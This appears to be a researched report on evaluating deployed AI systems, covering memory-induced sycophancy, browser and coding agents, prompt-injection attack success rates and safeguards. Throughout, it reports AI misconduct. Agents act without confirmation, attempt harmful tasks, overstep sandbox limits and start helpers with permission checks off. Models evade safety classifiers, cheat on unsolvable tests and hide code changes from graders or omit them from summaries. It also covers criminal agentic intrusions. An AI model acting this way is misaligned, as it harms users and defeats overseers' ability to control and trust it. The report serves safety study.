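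Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a related question with a known answer. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the answer the user's mistake implied, out of the questions it had answered correctly without context.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
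|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Memory made a large difference on moral questions but little on science. A test using the full conversation would have missed most of the effect on moral questions, so testing long conversations is not enough to test memory. The researchers took their dilemmas from a collection that excluded controversial norms, which weakens the objection that an assistant should respect a user's moral views.

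The notes did more damage than the full history largely because extraction left things out. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes for each moral question, and these could keep the user's opinion but drop the assistant's objection to it. Bensal and colleagues also compared an assistant that supported the user's mistake with one that criticised it. With Mem0, the later rate of sycophancy was 43.7% after support and 42.1% after criticism. It fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction, presumably because the notes then recorded the change of mind. When the user had been right in the earlier conversation, accurate notes from the memory systems corrected 72–87% of the moral answers that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

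Notes can cause trouble even when the user has said nothing false. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, a simulated user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a later session, the agent was given a high-stakes task, such as changing a payment, and should have checked with the user first. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking in 66–81% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35–58%. Without memory, both did so less than 1% of the time.

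Extraction was again part of the problem. The researchers judged that 93% of 599 notes gave broader permission than the user had. But when agents received the original transcript instead of the notes, the two models still acted unsafely in 10–60% of cases, so better notes would not fully solve the problem. The scenarios contained no malicious content, so a filter for it would not have helped. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose this failure, so the rates are not estimates of how often it happens in real work.

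In other test conversations, users asked for kindness after a painful event. With notes from these conversations, Sonnet 4.6 failed to catch 29.3% of wrong mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%. Notes from users who had asked for tougher criticism made Opus 4.7 too critical, and the share of sound arguments in which it invented flaws rose from about 1% to 60%. A test only for excessive agreement would miss this second error or even count it as an improvement.

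Newer models were not reliably safer. In another experiment, agents first made legitimate repairs to outdated software tests and kept notes on how they did it. They then took a benchmark in which the tests contradict the instructions, so that passing requires cheating. The notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the older Sonnet 4.6's rate by only four points. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose from 18% to 19%. A developer that replaces its model therefore can't assume that earlier memory test results still hold.

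### How OpenAI tests conversations that build up

After the flattery incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. In October 2025, besides its tests of emotional reliance, it added mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. It also built a set of long conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, choosing ones likely to make a model fail. OpenAI reported that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, and published further details of this work in an addendum to GPT-5's system card. It has since described new evaluations that simulate extended mental-health conversations.

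Many tests still put all the warning signs in one message. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes one in which a user who has just lost a job asks which bridges in New York are above a certain height. If the user had mentioned the job loss in one chat on Monday and asked about bridges in a new chat on Thursday, neither message would look alarming by itself. Memory could make ChatGPT safer in that case by connecting the two messages, and a test with fresh prompts would miss this benefit.

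OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, a separate kind of memory made up of short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests that spread the signs over several conversations, OpenAI's changes improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, the gains were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others.

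OpenAI does not give the starting rates or say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. If a model had responded safely 40% of the time, a 50% improvement could mean 60% or 90%. The tests also don't cover the ordinary memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise replies, so they can't show whether that memory makes ChatGPT more likely to agree with a user in distress.

OpenAI also scored the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. To check for side effects, it compared everyday chats with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. That is a sensible way to test whether the summaries annoy people, but users had also preferred the flattering GPT-4o.

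## Browsing, files and connected accounts

The notes in a memory system come from the user's conversations. A product that can open web pages, read files or sign in to someone's email also takes in text that other people wrote, and it can act on that text by sending a message or placing an order.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday. Software around the model, known as the harness, opens a website and shows the model the page. The model chooses an action, such as typing a date into a box, and the harness carries it out. The harness then shows the model the changed page, and the loop repeats until the agent has booked the ticket or given up. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes two ways to show a model a page. The harness can turn the page's code into text and label each button and field, so the model only has to name the one to click.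 Or it can supply a picture on which the model picks a point, and some agents use both methods.

The same loop applies to files and accounts, with a document or an inbox in place of the web page. The model often reaches them through connectors, which link it directly to services such as Google Drive or Slack.

A conventional chat test covers little of what can go wrong when an agent uses web pages, files and connected accounts. The tester types all the input in a chat test, but an agent that summarises an inbox also reads emails from other people. Some of those emails may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A user can also ignore a bad answer, but may learn of a bad action, such as sending an email, only after the agent has taken it. Anthropic says browsing is risky for both reasons, because any page, advertisement or embedded document could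 carry an attack, and agents can take many actions that an attacker could exploit, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

### Use after the launches

Browser agents have not had a lasting surge like the one in image-making. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, came closest. According to Palazzolo and Muppidi in The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?*, it reached four million weekly users around its launch, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users, but fell below one million within a few months. The usage figures come from one unnamed person, who also said people didn't quite know what to do with the product. The peak was only 0.6% of the 680 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, so it would barely have shown up in statistics on all ChatGPT messages.

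Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, had less success. Axios reported in *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) that when Atlas launched on 21 October 2025, it ran only on Macs, and only paying subscribers could use its agent mode. It never reached Windows or phones, and it stopped working on 9 August 2026. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reports in *OpenAI用1年时间证明，你并不用为AI换浏览器* (2026) that all AI browsers together held less than 1% of the browser market over that period, while Google's Chrome stayed at about two-thirds.

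The best evidence on what people do with a browser agent comes from Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study by Perplexity and Harvard, analysed hundreds of millions of requests from 9 July to 22 October 2025. The study period ended the day before Perplexity began releasing a major update to the agent, because the update might have changed how people used it.

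Perplexity released Comet in stages. Subscribers paying $200 a month and some people from a waiting list got it in July, subscribers paying $20 a month began to get it in August, and everyone could use it from 2 October. Yang and colleagues describe steady growth that sped up after the October opening. About half of all agent requests came in the last 21 of the 106 days, so the daily average in those three weeks was roughly four times the earlier average. This ratio overstates any jump on 2 October, because use was already growing and the earlier average includes the first weeks, when few people had access.

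Newcomers probably account for most of the acceleration. People who gained access in October made 32.7% of all agent requests in the study, or about two-thirds of the requests made in the last three weeks. Existing users made the rest in those weeks, at a daily rate perhaps 40% above their earlier average. Steady growth could explain that increase without a sudden change in habits. The study found that the average user who gained access in July made nine times as many agent requests as the average user who gained access in October, but the July group had about five times as long to make them.

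Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of agent requests. Learning and research accounted for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. Help with course exercises was the most common single task, at 9%. People working in digital technology were the largest occupational group, at 28% of the agent's users. Personal tasks made up 55% of requests, and the rest were for work or education.

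The list of sites matters more for safety. Google Docs received 12% of agent requests, email services 11%, LinkedIn 9% and YouTube 7%. Strangers can write to users through email and LinkedIn, which together accounted for a fifth of requests. The sixteen sites or groups of sites with shares above 1% covered 64% of requests, so a test limited to them would miss more than a third. Users' first requests were more often about travel and media than their later ones, so a test based on first requests would give those topics too much weight.

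Errors can also occur in Comet before the agent does anything, when software uses the user's words and the open page to determine whether a request needs browser control. In Perplexity's tests, about one in ten activations of the agent was a mistake, so it may have started for some people who only wanted an answer.

The study left out business accounts and private browsing, and early users of a new browser are unusually keen on technology. There is little evidence on other products. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for AI agents, notes that little is known about which websites and systems the agents reach.

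OpenAI moved the browsing agent from Atlas into the ChatGPT desktop app and also offers ChatGPT inside Chrome, as it explains in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) concluded that the separate browser had failed but its function had survived. People can now use the agent without changing browsers, which removes one obstacle to a future jump in use. In Chrome, Chat mode only reads the user's open tabs, while Work mode can send messages, fill in forms and download files, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026). Switching from Chat to Work mode can therefore give the same model many more ways to do harm on the same page.

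ChatGPT Work, the agent behind that mode, had a busier launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Work and the coding agent Codex together passed 10 million weekly users less than two weeks after Work's release on 9 July 2026. Codex alone had about 8 million by mid-July. OpenAI also released a new model that month and repeatedly reset usage limits, so it is unclear from the total how much of the growth came from Work.

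### The same harmful request in chat and in a browser

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in conversation. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models still refuse when they are using a browser. The researchers wrote chat and browser versions of 100 harmful tasks. For example, the chat version might ask for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version would add an address to send it to. To avoid real damage, the researchers built 40 mock websites for 77 of the tasks and used live sites or demonstration pages for the others.

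OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The table shows how often eight models from 2024 attempted the browser tasks when the researchers used no tricks to get around refusals.

| Model behind the agent | Harmful tasks attempted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 25% |
| o1-mini | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% |
| o1-preview | 13% |
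| Claude 3 Opus | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10% |

The gap between chat and browser was widest for the two GPT-4 models and smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, so a developer could not have estimated browser results by applying a standard correction to chat results. At GPT-4o's rates, moving one in ten harmful requests from chat to the browser would raise the overall share of harmful requests the model attempted from 12% to about 18%, even if the requests were no worse.

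*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang et al., 2025) found a similar gap between a web agent and the model inside it. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the model on its own refused every malicious task, while the agent failed to refuse 46.6% of them.

One possible explanation is the amount of text an agent receives. Kumar and colleagues tested this by placing a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before each chat request. Only Gemini became noticeably more willing to comply. Giving the models imitation tools, such as one for sending email, also made little difference. Neither length nor tools alone can explain GPT-4o's result, so the remaining explanations are the two combined or some other part of the agent's set-up. Kumar and colleagues suspect that refusal training contained too few examples of models working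 as agents. Chiang and colleagues point to three features of the set-up: the user's request sits inside the standing instructions, the model works in several steps, and it receives a running record of pages and past actions.

Refusals can be less reliable when a model works in steps. In a chat, a refusal usually ends the exchange, but in some of the agents' logs, the model refused several times in a row and then took an action anyway. If a model refused 90% of the time at each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, it would act at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Real steps are not independent, because the earlier refusals are part of the input to the next one. Even so, a chat test that grades only one reply would miss a model that refuses at first and acts later.

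Some harmful tasks also consist of steps that look harmless. Clicking on a competitor's advertisement hundreds of times to run up its bill is fraud, but each click looks like ordinary behaviour. A model that judges each click separately may not refuse any of them.

Kumar and colleagues ran the models in OpenHands, an open-source framework, without the safeguards that a company might add, so the 74% is not a failure rate for a product such as ChatGPT agent. They graded the results with GPT-4o, which made mistakes in both directions, but too few to account for a gap of 62 percentage points. The requests also differed slightly, because the browser versions were more specific than the chat versions. Chiang and colleagues warn that mock websites can also give misleading results.

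Newer models refuse more reliably, at least on their developers' own tests. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of harmful agent tasks, Opus 4.5 refused 88.4% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 77.7%. Kumar and colleagues used different tasks, so these figures don't measure progress since 2024. Even the best of these models refused fewer than nine in ten harmful tasks.

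A model can also do worse than similar models in chat but not in agent tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer tasks about as often as the company's other recent models, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests in chat somewhat more often.

### Tests of prompt injection

Refusal tests use harmful requests from the user, whereas prompt injection tests pair a harmless request with an attack that the testers plant in a page, email or file. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted.

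Anthropic has published several such rates for its Chrome extension, which lets Claude read pages and act on them through the user's own logins. Before a small trial in August 2025, the company ran 123 test cases. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded when Claude acted without asking for approval, and in one test Claude emptied a user's inbox, as eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported. Safeguards cut the rate to 11.2%, which Willison still called "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that anyone should release such a product without complete protection.

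In November, Anthropic tested newer models with an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. It made 100 attempts in each test environment. When the extension became generally available in 2026, the company announced results from a harder set of attacks supplied by professional red teamers. The table covers these tests and the one from August 2025.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
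|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Trial version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, harder attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, harder attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Opus 4.5 ran with the best safeguards of November 2025, and Opus 5 with those of 2026. With the 2026 safeguards, Claude Fable 5 let through 0.3% of attacks, all of which Anthropic judged to be low severity. Anthropic retired the older test because none of the latest models had failed it, even without these safeguards.

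Opus 5 had similar results in another set of tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's system card, which reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in the same card that Opus 5 improved more on prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety.

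The improvement seems real, because Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.5 on the same harder attacks without any safeguards. It is less clear how close prompt injection is to being solved. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### From an attack set to ordinary use

Results for Opus 4.5 show how much the success rate of attacks depends on which attacks are used. With the safeguards of November 2025, the model let through 1.4% of attacks in the first test and 16.7% in the second, which used new attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had also changed the grader and let the model reason before acting. But the estimated benefit of the safeguards fell too, from a cut of more than four-fifths in the success rate of the old attacks to a cut of only a twentieth for the new ones.

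Ordinary use differs from both tests in another way, because most pages contain no attack at all. The share of tasks that an attacker hijacks is

h = e × s

where e is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack and s is the share of those attacks that succeed. If one task in 10,000 met an attack and 11.2% of attacks succeeded, attackers would hijack about 1.1 of every 100,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that is 11 people a day. An attack set can estimate s for attacks like those it contains, but it gives no information about e.

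Attackers also control part of this calculation. Unlike ordinary users, they tailor their requests to a model's weak points, and they can reuse whatever works on as many pages as they like. The value of e may rise when a product becomes popular or when a launch gives agents access to inboxes, and one new technique can raise s overnight. A low rate on known attacks therefore supports a forecast only while attackers keep using those attacks.

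A low success rate per attempt can become a high one over many attempts. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.997^100, or 26%. In practice, successes probably cluster in a few scenarios, so repeating an attempt helps only in those. A user can't tell from the average rate whether they are in one of them.

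The 0% result for Opus 5 comes from 129 scenarios, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. That bound applies, at best, only to attacks like those in the set.

Anthropic's recent percentages also include only attacks that reached the model, so a poisoned email that the agent never opened isn't counted. Opus 4.5 encountered fewer of the planted attacks than the newer models did, and its 17.6% would be lower as a share of all planted attacks. Leaving out the attacks it never encountered makes the figure a better measure of the model's resistance but a worse measure of the user's risk.

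### Confirmations, site limits and monitors

Developers reply that users depend on the whole product, which can stop a harmful action even when the model makes a mistake. In the August 2025 trial of Claude's Chrome extension, users could limit it to particular sites and had to confirm high-risk actions such as publishing or making a purchase. Anthropic also blocked whole categories of sites, including financial services.

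Blocking bank sites protects the user's money even from attacks nobody has seen before, which testing the model could not guarantee. But people want agents to work in the places where an attack could hurt them. Blocking email would have ruled out 11% of the agent requests in the Comet study. Confirmation requests protect users only if users read them, and someone who has approved many harmless actions may not look closely at the next one.

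Until 2026, Claude normally needed the user's approval for each action in Chrome. The released version lets a classifier approve actions it judges safe, although users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Separate detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, scan each page or email as it arrives. When one flags a likely attack, the system warns Claude to treat the text with suspicion. The classifier then compares Claude's proposed action with the user's original request and blocks the action if they don't match.

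Unlike a filter for suspicious text, this second check doesn't have to recognise the attack. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to forward an email, the check only has to notice the mismatch. It should work less well when the harmful action resembles the requested one, such as when an attack changes a figure in a reply the user asked for. It also gives little protection against the tasks that Kumar and colleagues tested, in which the user wants the harm and the action matches the request. For those tasks, the classifier has to judge whether the action itself is safe.

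The results for Opus 5 support the developers' argument, since the added safeguards stopped every attack that had got past the model. With Opus 4.5, however, the safeguards added very little. Both results are for one company's product, and other agents have worked differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that ChatGPT agent asked for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet carried on by itself once a task had begun. Perplexity had published research on defences against prompt injection, but the Index found no safety evaluation of Comet's agent and no third-party test.

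Safeguards also fail if the model works around them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those models, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with the permission checks turned off. If a model lets through 3.8% of attacks and a monitor misses 5% of bad actions, multiplying the two gives a combined failure rate of 0.19%. That calculation assumes the two failures are independent, which they aren't if the model evades its monitor.

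## Coding agents

A coding agent uses the same loop as an agent that books a train ticket, but works through a command line instead of a web page. A chatbot returns code as text, which the user has to paste into a project, run, and correct if it fails. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, works inside the project. If a user asks why a login page rejects valid passwords, the agent searches the files for the relevant code, changes it, and runs the project's automated tests. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to make another change, and it continues until the tests pass or it needs an answer from the user.

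One prompt to a coding agent can lead to many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. Prompts from people who seemed expert in the task led to about 12 actions, and prompts from novices to about five. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. If one action in 10,000 did serious damage, about one in 250 typical sessions, with 40 actions each, would include such an action.

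### Coding outside the chat data

Technical help fell from 12% to around 5% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, even though the number of technical messages more than doubled. These figures exclude Codex and requests other software sends to OpenAI's models through the API, so coding work that moved there would look like a loss of interest in coding. OpenAI warns that its public series "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases".

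It is hard to say how much coding work moved away from ChatGPT, because technical help's share of messages would have fallen even if every programmer had stayed. Hundreds of millions of new users joined, many of them for other reasons. If technical help had kept its 12% share, people would have sent about 310 million technical messages a day in June 2025 instead of about 130 million. Because the new users account for some of that 180 million difference, it is not an estimate of the coding that went elsewhere.

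Codex probably explains little of the fall, because even OpenAI's staff had barely started using it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's tokens through August 2025, which was after the ChatGPT study period ended. Coding tools from other companies may have drawn more people away, but the ChatGPT data can't show where they went.

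By June 2026, Codex produced more than 85% of the average OpenAI employee's output tokens. Engineers switched gradually and passed the halfway point by December 2025. Lawyers, recruiters and finance staff switched later but much faster, passing it around April 2026. Most other workplaces have probably moved more slowly, because OpenAI's employees have easy access to the product and good reasons to try it.

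Token counts also exaggerate the shift to agents, because agents write much more than chatbots. Suppose a chat reply takes 500 tokens and an agent's task takes 20,000. Someone who gave the agent one request in ten would produce more than 80% of their tokens with it. Developers need to count requests or tasks as well as tokens to see how their usage mix is changing.

### Jumps in the number of users

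Fortune (2026) reported in March that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users, over three times as many as before OpenAI released the GPT-5.3 Codex model in early February. In April, the number grew from three million to four million in two weeks, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users*. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million on 2 June, and the number reached about eight million by mid-July. The table converts these figures to approximate weekly growth rates.

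| Period in 2026 | Weekly users, millions | Average growth per week |
|---|---|---|
| Early February to early March | 0.5 to 1.6 | 32% |
| Early March to early April | 1.6 to 3 | 13% |
| Two weeks in April | 3 to 4 | 15% |
| Late April to early June | 4 to 5 | 4% |
| Early June to mid-July | 5 to 8 | 8% |

Growth was fastest just after the February launches and sped up again in July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and another model. This suggests that launches brought people in suddenly, but it doesn't show which ones. In February, OpenAI introduced both a new model and a desktop app for Codex, which more than a million people had downloaded by early March. In April, it added image generation and the ability to operate a computer about a week before announcing four million users. The figures are milestones that the company chose to publish, and they are too far apart to distinguish an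 overnight jump from a few weeks of rapid growth.

By June 2026, about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers other than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Among people with individual accounts, the number of non-developers using Codex each week rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, though from a very low base.

Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying programs, changing their settings and monitoring them, rose from 14% to 21%.

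The last change matters most for accidents, because a mistake in a running system can reach its users at once. If, hypothetically, serious mistakes occurred in 1% of sessions involving running systems and 0.1% of all others, the change from 14% to 21% would raise the overall rate from about 0.23% to 0.29%. That is an increase of more than a quarter, with the same model and the same number of users. A developer that had tested its agent only on bug fixes would not know the actual failure rates.

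### A gradual increase in autonomy

The way people used Claude Code changed less abruptly than the number of Codex users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures how long Claude Code works after a prompt before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and at least 45 minutes by early January 2026.

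That increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasons that if better models were the only cause, each release should have produced a sharp jump. It thinks experienced users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, while the product kept improving. The figures are seven-day averages, which would spread an overnight jump over a week but not over three months.

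However, a change in the user base could have hidden a jump. New users tend to give the agent less freedom, so many of them joining at once could offset longer sessions among existing users. Anthropic suggests that something like this happened after mid-January, when the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may also have brought narrower tasks from work.

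The share of sessions in which people let Claude Code act without approving each step also rose gradually with experience, from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Part of the difference may be that the heaviest users were more permissive from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they were still watching what it did.

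These results are good evidence that not every launch causes a sudden change in use. The longest turns kept lengthening at much the same pace when new models came out, so the previous month would have been a reasonable guide to the next. But the study covers one product over a few months, and it compares model releases rather than new features. TechSpot's account of the ChatGPT usage study describes the opposite pattern in chat, where long-standing users often sent the same number of messages for long periods and sent more only after a new feature or upgrade.

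A new default setting could also change autonomy suddenly. At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. By September, Anthropic had made auto mode the default. In this mode, a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous and lets the others proceed. If nine in ten new users kept the default, the share of their sessions without step-by-step approval would rise from about 20% to at least 90%, even if nobody trusted the agent more than before. No one could have predicted that increase from the previous winter's smooth trend.

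People now also give agents much longer jobs. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, about 70% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and about 26% had made one that would take more than eight. A language model made these estimates from transcripts, and OpenAI treats them as approximate. Among OpenAI's own staff, the heaviest 1% of users regularly had several agents working at once, for a total of more than 60 hours of work in a day, which is too much for anyone to follow step by step.

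### Accidents, overreach and cheating

A coding agent may run a command that deletes the wrong folder, and the user may discover the mistake too late. A grader that checks only text might pass the command because it contains nothing forbidden.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. It found such actions significantly less common in Claude Opus 4.8 than in the two previous Opus models, but saw milder cases when its own staff used Opus 4.8. People were involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's API, and about 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most mistakes can therefore be undone, but at that rate, a million actions a day would include about 8,000 irreversible ones.

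An agent can also do far more than the user wanted while following the request literally. In an account that Willison published on his blog in October 2026, someone asked an agent called Astra to improve a product's security. Astra disabled every feature, with a note to turn each one back on after the security fixes. The request was harmless, so a test of refusals would have missed the problem.

Agents deliberately try to get round limits less often in recent tests. Anthropic (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 in scenarios designed to tempt it out of its sandbox, a closed-off environment that gives an agent only the access it needs. The model tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Each time, it only read information, stopped when it met a stronger barrier, and reported what it had done.

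Cheating on tests is a particular problem for coding agents because their work is often considered finished when the tests pass. Instead of fixing the program, an agent can rewrite the test or add code that works only for the test's examples. To measure this, researchers give agents tasks that can't be solved honestly, so any pass must be a cheat. According to a digest of an Anthropic system card titled *Claude Code*, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of such tasks, and on 20.0% when it was instructed not to. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without that instruction and 37.5% with it.

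All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the test may have had only 40 tasks. In that case, without the warning, one model cheated on 15 tasks and the other on 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates are also weak evidence of how often the models would cheat in ordinary projects, where an honest solution usually exists.

Cheating by a coding agent does more harm if the agent hides it. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the automatic system that graded its work. Anthropic then gave several models records of those sessions and asked them to summarise the work, without telling them about the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the changes 96.2% of the time. Its omissions in the other 3.8% matter more than similar omissions in a chat, because the summary may be all that the user reads after an agent has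 worked unattended for an hour.

### Criminal use

Criminals benefit from the same ability to complete a task. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations run by suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, the attackers used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack, not just to answer questions, though people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

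In one case, an attacker broke into a software supplier and took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used customised Claude Code instructions to run much of its operation. When security products detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

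In November 2025, Anthropic described a largely autonomous cyberattack campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. It says every type of attacker it investigated, including people acting alone, has since adopted the same way of working. That would be a rapid change in use, but the evidence comes from cases that Anthropic detected and selected as the most notable, so it can't show how common such attacks are or how quickly they grew. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards.

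Chat tests are a poor guide to this kind of misuse. As with some of the harmful browser tasks, many of the steps look harmless because legitimate work routinely involves listing a server's users or copying a database. One attacker also spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the activity would have come from a real customer's account.

### Testing an agent with its own tools

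Developers can instead test harmful requests inside the product. *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, an article reproduced online, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious requests in one coding test. If the requests were independent, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below about 2%. The model did worse in a separate test inside Claude Code, but that test used different requests, so the product may not explain the whole difference. The Decoder reports a similar problem with Opus 4.6, which misused graphical tools in ways that Anthropic rarely or never saw in text conversations.

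Anthropic now runs a standard test with Claude Code's real tools and standing instructions. The test has 61 harmful requests, such as writing malware or software to spy on someone without consent, and 61 sensitive requests the agent should help with, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Anthropic runs each request ten times. The table shows results from its cards for Opus 4.8 and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and from its October 2026 summary for Haiku 5.5.

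| Model | Harmful requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 95.1% | 92.1% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 98.9% |

The newer models in the table refuse fewer harmful requests than Opus 4.8 but are more helpful with permitted ones. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, refused 81.0% of harmful requests. Anthropic may have accepted more risk in return for fewer mistaken refusals, but it also updates the test between releases, so part of the change may come from the test rather than the models. The same model, Mythos 5.1, scored 90.3% in September and 88.5% in the October summary.

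The 610 runs of the harmful requests also come from only 61 requests, each run ten times. If all the runs were independent, the 90.3% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the ten runs of each request usually gave the same result, the margin would be closer to 7.4 points, which is larger than the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Haiku 5.5.

All of these refusal rates were measured without the additional safeguards that may operate in the released product, and Anthropic gives no matching rates with them switched on. The 19% of harmful requests that Opus 5.5 failed to refuse would therefore not necessarily all succeed in practice. Some earlier tests did include one safeguard, which reminded the agent each time it read a file to consider whether the file was malicious. Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.9% of harmful requests with this reminder and 89.3% in a later test, after Anthropic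 had removed it. The test had also changed, so these figures can't show that the reminder made the model refuse less often, but Anthropic had concluded that it no longer provided any measurable benefit.

For prompt injection, Anthropic does publish attack success rates with and without a safeguard, in this case detectors that scan what the agent reads. The table shows the rates from its September 2026 card, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios.

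| Model | Successful attempts, no detectors | Successful attempts, with detectors | Scenarios broken, no detectors | Scenarios broken, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

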